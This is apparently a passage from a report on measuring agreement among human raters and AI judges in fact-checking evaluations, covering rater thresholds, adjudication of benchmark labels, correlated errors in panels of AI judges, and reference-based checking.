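Merging two labels hardly improved agreement on the use of evidence, and the labels themselves may have been part of the problem. "Yes" meant that the note supported at least one statement in the answer, while "refutes" meant that it contradicted at least one. An answer with both a supported and a contradicted statement fits both definitions, so two raters could understand it the same way and still choose different labels. Rating each claim separately avoids this problem.

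### When raters have the source in view

The medical students did not always agree even though they had the clinical note, so a source does not guarantee agreement. Its effect on agreement seems to depend partly on how much raters have to read and how finely they have to grade.

Raters agreed very often when they were given the passage that decided the claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from AI answers. Two additional annotators relabelled 50 of the claims as supported, refuted or undecided, using only the claim and the passage behind the original judgment. Both matched the benchmark's label on 94% of the claims. That figure is weak evidence of how often people would agree if they had to find the passage themselves.

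In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts agreed on 64% of 129 facts when they checked them against a full review article and chose among labels such as supported, contradicted and not supported. They agreed on 78% of 119 facts when they only had to say whether a single paragraph covered each fact. The work took about six minutes per fact. The tasks differed in both the length of the text and the number of labels, so either could explain the gap.

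In the older audit of AI search engines, Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 250 responses with the cited web pages available. Pairs of workers agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% of the time on whether a statement's citations together fully supported it. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. Agreement of 82.2% would correspond to a Fleiss's kappa of 0.64 if half of the statements were supported, but 0.44 if four in five were.

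The same workers agreed on fluency 88.5% of the time after the researchers grouped the ratings into disagree, neutral and agree. Because the workers rated most responses highly for fluency, much of that agreement could be chance, so the higher raw figure does not show that people judge fluency more consistently than support.

At the TREC 2024 search evaluation, human judges rated whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to the sentences that cited them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared these ratings with GPT-4o's in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. The human judge and GPT-4o agreed on 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. They agreed on 72% of another 4,165 pairs, where the judge could see GPT-4o's label before deciding. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published label counts, was 0.33 for the first set and 0.57 for the second. The two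 sets covered different topics, but seeing the label probably drew some judges towards it.

To compare human judges with each other, Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge recheck 537 pairs. Cohen's kappa between this judge and the original judges was −0.03 in one condition and 0.07 in the other. This does not mean that people agree on support no better than chance, because the sample included only pairs on which the original judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. Whenever the independent judge sided with GPT-4o, that judge disagreed with the original one. The sample also left out all the easy cases.

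### What the comparison can show

Raw agreement was 82% among Liu's crowd workers, who had the source in view, and roughly 80% among the NewsBench experts, who did not. The experts' figure of 0.39 is Krippendorff's alpha, not raw agreement, so comparing it with the crowd workers' 82% does not show that seeing the source doubles agreement.

Any remaining difference could have several causes. The crowd workers judged only whether a particular page supported a statement, while the NewsBench experts judged whether the statement was true. The experts could also search for evidence separately and find different sources. The claims, raters and mix of labels differed too.

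A fair test would give the same claims to similar raters and vary only whether they could see the source. None of these studies did that. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues came closest. They planted errors in summaries of stories and asked raters whether particular clauses were faithful. All the raters had the full story, but some also saw highlights on the sentences most likely to matter. Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.71 without highlights, 0.64 with highlights chosen by software, and 0.63 with highlights chosen by the researchers. Accuracy was 92% or 93% in every condition, so the highlights had little room to help.

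The evidence suggests that people can agree very closely on whether a given passage supports a claim, at least when the passage is short and clearly relevant. They can disagree much more when they have to find the passage and decide how much it has to prove. A rater with no source has to do both from memory, but these studies do not measure how much this reduces agreement.

### Carelessness, thresholds and real ambiguity

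Two raters may disagree because one was careless, because they applied different thresholds, or because the case has no single right verdict. An agreement statistic cannot show which of these is the cause, but other evidence sometimes can.

Careless raters make mistakes they would correct on a second look. When Thakur and colleagues examined disputed pairs, they found that human judges had sometimes overlooked support stated plainly in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked "full support" when the passage offered none, perhaps because they relied on their own knowledge of the topic. Asking raters to copy out the sentence they based their judgment on would expose both mistakes.

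Another test is to give raters the same item twice, as Bologna and colleagues did with six answers. When judging each answer as a whole, the physicians repeated their own verdict 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% of the time for communicating risks. Raters who cannot reproduce their own verdicts will not reliably match anyone else's. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions, but pathologists in one study were similarly inconsistent, matching their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality.

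When one rater has a stricter threshold than the other, most of their disagreements run in the same direction. Suppose the first rater still marks 10 of the 100 claims as unsupported, but the second, stricter rater marks those 10 and another 12. Raw agreement remains 88%, but Cohen's kappa is 0.57 instead of 0.33. In the original example, each rater marked 6 claims that the other approved, so a difference in overall strictness could not explain the disagreement.

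In *VISTA* (2025), a study of factual claims in dialogue, annotators disagreed with the original labels of existing benchmarks on 26.4% of turns. In 86.7% of those cases, the annotators labeled as unverifiable a turn that the benchmark had treated as verifiable. Random errors would have been split more evenly between the two directions.

Shared rules can bring annotators' thresholds closer together. In *FECT* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated claims about customer service calls against the transcripts. At first, each had a different idea of what "factual" meant, and Cohen's kappa between two annotators was 0.28. It rose after they received a common guideline that told them to break each claim into small pieces and check each one.

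Differences in strictness explain only part of why raters disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion accounted for 15.8%, and 81.8% remained unexplained.

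That last figure overstates the disagreement because it includes variation caused by some answers being better than others. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between raters of the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11 here. The variance due to leniency was 0.0043, about 4% of that, so leniency explains little of the disagreement even by this stricter comparison. A physician might still be strict about dosages and relaxed about follow-up advice, which would not show up as overall leniency.

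Real ambiguity should survive a second reading. In HealthBench, however, it did not seem to cause disagreement. Other physicians had labelled some of the questions as medically uncertain and others as unclear or lacking necessary information:

| Type of question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

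Experts can agree that an answer handles a medical question well even when nobody knows the right answer. They find it harder to agree when the question leaves out facts they need. However, these physicians were judging whether answers met criteria. Medical uncertainty may be more of a problem for raters who must call an unsettled claim true or false. The type of question also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician rated the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the rest came from individual physicians being inconsistent and how much came from stable differences of opinion between them.

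Unclear claims also make agreement harder, because raters have to guess what a claim means before they can judge the evidence for it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether citations fully supported 80 claims, and many found the claims from one AI system confusing. Excluding that system's claims raised the researchers' agreement with an AI judge from 69% to 75%.

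Experts sometimes disagree even when they have the same evidence. *Decide less, communicate more* had five medical experts judge five claims using the same abstracts, after several rounds of improvements to the task. For three of the claims, all five experts found no relevant abstracts. For the other two, only half of the verdicts were that no abstract was relevant. Five claims are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

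An evaluator can investigate by returning a sample of disputed items to the same raters without showing them their earlier verdicts, and asking each to quote the deciding evidence:

- If the raters now agree, carelessness was the likely cause.
- If they quote the same evidence and the same rater is stricter each time, they have different thresholds, and a clearer rule should help.
- If each rater repeats the same verdict and neither is consistently stricter, the claim itself may be ambiguous, and no rule for raters will fix that without an arbitrary choice.

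### What adjudication hides

Most benchmarks publish a single label per item, so someone has to resolve disagreements between raters. For NewsBench, a senior expert made the final decision. That is reasonable when one rater has made a mistake, but when the raters had different thresholds, it makes the senior expert's threshold the standard, and the final label looks as certain as one on which everyone agreed.

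Final labels can also remain doubtful. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 NewsBench claims that the experts had marked true and the AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was open to serious question. These were the most suspicious labels, so the share of doubtful labels among all claims would be much lower.

Niwa and colleagues merged labels automatically, letting a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information", so one annotator who found evidence outweighed two who found none. This makes sense when evidence is hard to find, because the annotator had to record the passage. But one annotator who misread a passage could also outweigh two who had read carefully. The procedure settled 98% of the factuality labels without discussion, but this figure does not measure agreement, because the rule could settle a label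 even when annotators disagreed.

The hospital study shows how much the method of combining ratings can matter. Soni and Demner-Fushman combined the same ratings by majority vote and with MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to reliable ones. By majority vote, 101 of the 2,800 answers contradicted the clinical note, compared with 393 under MACE, almost four times as many. Someone who saw only the final labels from one method would not know that the other gave such a different count.

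Benchmark developers can show how much raters disagreed by publishing every rater's original label, the agreement before adjudication and the share of items that needed adjudication. Evaluators could then score an AI judge separately on claims where experts agreed and claims where they disagreed, since a judge that gives the same label as an overruled expert has not necessarily made a mistake.

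## What agreement among AI judges does and does not show

AI judges are cheap to run, so evaluators often put the same answer to several of them and trust the majority. Their agreement is not a reliable substitute for a missing source. If three judges have all learned the drying theory, all three will approve answer A, and the second and third verdicts add no evidence to the first.

### Why a panel needs independent errors

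Suppose three judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, all three accept a given false claim 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and exactly two accept it 9.6% of the time. A majority vote therefore accepts 10.4% of false claims, about half as many as a single judge, and a rule that requires unanimity accepts only 0.8%.

If the judges tend to miss the same claims, unanimous errors become more common. If these errors were three times as common, their rate would rise from 0.8% to 2.4%. If the three judges always made the same errors, the rate would be 20%, and the panel would be no better than one judge.

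This makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. Suppose half of all claims are true, and all three judges accept 51.2% of the true ones, as independent judges would if each accepted 80%. If their errors are independent, 1.5% of the claims they unanimously accept are false. With the threefold excess, 4.5% are false.

A few shared misconceptions can produce an excess of that size. Suppose one false claim in ten is a popular belief that each judge accepts 60% of the time, and each judge accepts 15.6% of the other false claims. Each judge still accepts 20% of false claims overall, but the share that all three accept is 0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.156³, or 2.5%.

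### Three judges and altered facts

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured this overlap. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name. Each set had 300 true claims and 300 false ones. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) received only the claim and answered "true" or "false". All three accepted a false claim that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games (the true number was 211) and another that Elton John received an award that had gone to Bruce Springsteen.

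The study uses two statistics. For each judge, write 1 beside every false claim it accepted and 0 beside every false claim it rejected.

- Error correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two judges' columns of 1s and 0s, averaged over all pairs of judges. It is 0 if the judges show no tendency to miss the same claims and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones.
- False-consensus lift is the share of false claims that all the judges accepted, divided by the share expected from independent errors. The expected share is the product of the judges' individual false acceptance rates. A lift of 1 matches independence, and the threefold excess above is a lift of 3.

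If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they will both accept the same 10.4% of false claims (0.2² + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

Zhou and Lin also built a third set by altering other attributes. The expected shares below follow from their published figures:

| What was altered | Error correlation | All three accepted | Expected if independent | Lift |
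|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.40 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Names | 0.37 | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18.1 |
| Other attributes | 0.26 | 0.3% | 0.006% | 54.6 |

The last three columns cover only false claims that GPT-4o had correctly rejected, which leaves out some claims that might be hard for any model. On all 300 false claims, the lift was 2.7 for numbers and 13.2 for names. To test whether chance could explain the excess, the researchers shuffled each judge's errors among the claims 3,000 times. For both numbers and names, fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles produced as many unanimous errors as the judges had made.

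Lift can be high even when a panel rarely makes unanimous errors. The judges unanimously accepted altered numbers about five times as often as altered names, although the lift for names was much higher. A typical judge accepted about 37% of the altered numbers but only 12% of the altered names. When errors are rare, the expected share of unanimous errors is so small that even a few give a large ratio. The lift of 54.6 comes from a single claim.

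Adding judges would not help much at these correlations. The average of n verdicts with an average correlation of ρ is only as stable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent verdicts. With ρ = 0.4, three judges count as 1.7 and nine as 2.1, and no number of judges would count as more than 2.5. Kohli's study *Nine judges, two effective votes*, which Zhou and Lin cite, has a similar figure in its title.

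### Why checking only disputed claims misses these errors

An evaluator who cannot afford to check everything might check only the claims on which the judges disagree. That rule never catches a unanimous error, because the judges did not disagree. Zhou and Lin compared it with other rules by letting the same three judges look at some claims again, this time with a trusted reference. For altered numbers, the average results on test sets of 300 claims were:

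| Claims checked against a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Verdicts with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those in dispute | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Those the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking the disputed claims removed every false acceptance that came from a two-to-one vote. The remaining 20.1% came from unanimous votes, so even a perfect checker of disputed claims would have missed them.

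Checking the accepted claims caught these errors with about the same number of extra verdicts, but it could not recover true claims that the majority had rejected. Based on the published figures, a combination would do better. Checking every claim except those rejected unanimously would accept 76.2% of the true claims and none of the false ones, using about 630 verdicts.

JuryProbe is a rule for deciding when to check accepted claims against references. An evaluator first tests the panel on claims already known to be false. If the error correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and the shuffling test shows that the shared errors are unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.05), the evaluator checks every claim that the majority accepts. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps the panel's verdicts. The reduction in errors comes entirely from the references, and the statistics only determine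 whether to use them.

### What trusted references changed

With trusted references, the three judges never all accepted the same altered number or name. This was an easy test, because each false claim was a small edit that its reference directly contradicted. The researchers therefore also tested the judges on 190 false claims from SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, with published abstracts as references. All three judges accepted 10 of these claims without the abstracts and none with them.

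Giving the judges abstracts as references made their errors rarer but not fully independent. Each judge still accepted 2% to 6% of the false scientific claims, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.31 to 0.11. Three judges with error rates that low would rarely all be wrong about the same claim, even if their errors overlapped somewhat.

Poor references helped less. A simple keyword search found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false scientific claims when it returned one sentence, and for 44% when it returned three. Checking accepted claims against a single retrieved sentence cut the panel's false acceptance rate from 21.1% to 1.6%, but also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to 29.5%. With three sentences, these rates were 2.1% and 32.6%.

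References could make the panel worse at rejecting false claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted 1.3% of these claims when it had no references and 13.8% when it used a reference for every claim. The judges were probably comparing the claim with the reference and overlooking the contradiction inside the claim.

A panel of larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B) unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the panel of smaller models, though it also accepted more of the true ones.

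Zhou and Lin say their rule guarantees no particular error rate. They tested only short, self-contained claims with yes-or-no verdicts, so the results may not carry over to long answers. A panel's test result can also stop applying when the kind of false claim changes. The small panel passed under the rule when tested on self-contradictory claims, but it accepted 42.9% of false claims when those were replaced with claims containing altered numbers. Zhou and Lin found no natural set of claims on which they could show that the panel's agreement was safe to trust without references.

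### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

The false claims in JuryProbe were false by construction. Most studies of AI judges use human grades instead, which may be wrong themselves.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI judges' grades with human labels on nine sets of material from seven benchmarks. Three of the judges were low-cost language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A fourth, Jev, is a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted grade and writes no explanation. Seven of the nine sets mostly used ordinal criteria, whose grades run in order from low to high.

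On all seven, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The figures below are average chance-corrected agreement, in a version that penalises large differences between grades more than small ones:

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
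| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long-form answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies based on a given fact | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When AI judges agree more with each other than with human labels, they may share errors, but noisy human labels could produce the same pattern even if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose two judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If 20% of the human labels are wrong, independently of the judges' errors, each judge will match only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels.

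Some labels in the study look wrong. One ChatGPT answer said that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of the three human raters graded the answer entirely accurate, but every judge graded it partially accurate, and all three language models pointed out the false claim. In this case, the judges' agreement reflected shared knowledge, but the scoring counted it as a shared error.

A shared offset is another possible explanation. If every judge graded exactly one level too low, the judges would agree perfectly with one another and never match the labels, even if they ranked the answers correctly. This largely happened with the essays, where 99.5% of Jev's errors were below the human grade. Noisy labels would have scattered errors in both directions. Raising every grade by one level would have increased the share of exact matches from 13–30% to 47–60%, depending on the judge. The raters had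 been trained on essays by school students learning English, so they may have applied a lower standard than the judges did.

Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each of the seven sets. The three language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. That comparison allows for a shared offset, so an offset alone cannot explain the excess. Noisy labels might explain part of it. The researchers knew how several raters had voted on 72 of these errors, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of them.

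A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed a similar pattern. The language models also made 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. But the Decider graded the essays about as accurately as a human rater, so AI judges do not all share the same biases.

### A baseline that never read the answers

The long-form set had 120 answers to questions from ELI5, some written by ChatGPT and the others by Reddit users. Crowd workers had graded them for factuality, amount of information and formality. Rao and Callison-Burch built a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. It matched the human grade 68.1% of the time. The AI judges, which read the answers, matched it between 65.0% and 71.7% of the time, and none differed significantly from the baseline.

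The baseline had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same grades it was used to predict. The judges also had higher chance-corrected agreement, at 0.43 to 0.51 against the baseline's 0.28, though nobody tested whether that difference was significant. But on factuality alone, the baseline matched 57% of the grades and Jev matched 41%. Some of Jev's mismatches may be like the SD card case, in which the raters missed an error. High agreement with these labels would not have been good evidence that a judge could check facts, since the baseline did about as well overall without using the text of the answers.

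In these comparisons, the language models graded one criterion at a time, which might have been expected to reduce any halo effect. When they read the whole rubric at once, the judges still agreed more with one another than with the labels on all seven sets, and the language models repeated 96.8% of Jev's most confident errors. On the long-form answers, agreement among the judges fell from 0.70 to 0.62, while their agreement with the labels fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. Using more expensive models or more reasoning also made little difference.

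The median grade from a panel of the judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's grade. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to medical questions that lacked necessary details. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether an answer expressed enough uncertainty. A vote among the AI judges did not correct this, partly because the researchers counted a two-two tie as approval. The comparison covered only 50 answers.

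In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three AI judges had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for three human annotators. The human figures were low partly because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, so they are not evidence that the annotators were careless or that the AI judges were better.

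### Agreement on rankings and on single answers

Judges can agree almost perfectly about which models are better while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks. Each judge's average scores put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For single answers by the same model, the correlation between judges averaged 0.72. Agreement averaged 0.67 on a stricter measure that also counts one judge always scoring higher than another as disagreement.

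Averaging explains part of the gap because it largely cancels out random errors in single scores. The models were also easy to rank because eight had no training in following instructions, and average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Telling such models apart is much easier than choosing between two good answers.

Averaging the judges' scores does not remove errors that the judges share. One task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company, and the answer projected rapid growth from paid after-school tutoring. The judges scored it above 9 out of 10 and missed that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. They agreed less when they were required to recall relevant knowledge before scoring. Claude lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

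The researchers looked closely at answers from two models, and the same procedure lowered average agreement from 0.64 to 0.43 for one and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. Song, Zheng and Xu conclude that much of the original agreement came from surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. That is plausible, but agreement may also have fallen because a longer procedure gives judges more chances to disagree. The study had no human scores, so it cannot show which set of verdicts was more accurate.

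Sharing rubric headings also raised agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric, agreement averaged 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when all the judges used the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria. The researchers attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared structure, since (0.62 − 0.24)/0.62 is about 62%. That 62% could still be real agreement, because judges with different rubrics may be measuring different qualities, and sharing headings gives them the same task.

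Agreement was also lower for the answers of stronger models, possibly because the judges have more trouble with good answers. But correlations also tend to fall when answers differ less in quality, even if the judges are just as accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns about this problem in measures of reliability. It also notes that judges with a higher Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, are not necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

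### Raw agreement and repeated verdicts

A single judge's agreement with people can be misleading too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two answers or declared a tie, the judges' raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38 to 0.51.

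The paper attributes the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement to chance, but ties also matter. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while the chance-corrected figures include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% raw agreement and a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 0.51 would correspond to raw agreement of about 67% with ties included. On that assumption, the drop from 84.9% to 67%, roughly half the gap, comes from ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap was between 6 and 21 percentage points.

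Agreement with people's preferences was also a poor guide to whether a judge could recognise a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where labels are based on objective correctness. Its chance-corrected agreement with those labels was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Agreement between a judge's own repeated verdicts is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.99 with itself when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed in 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. In those cases, the judge was reliably responding to something other than the answers' content.
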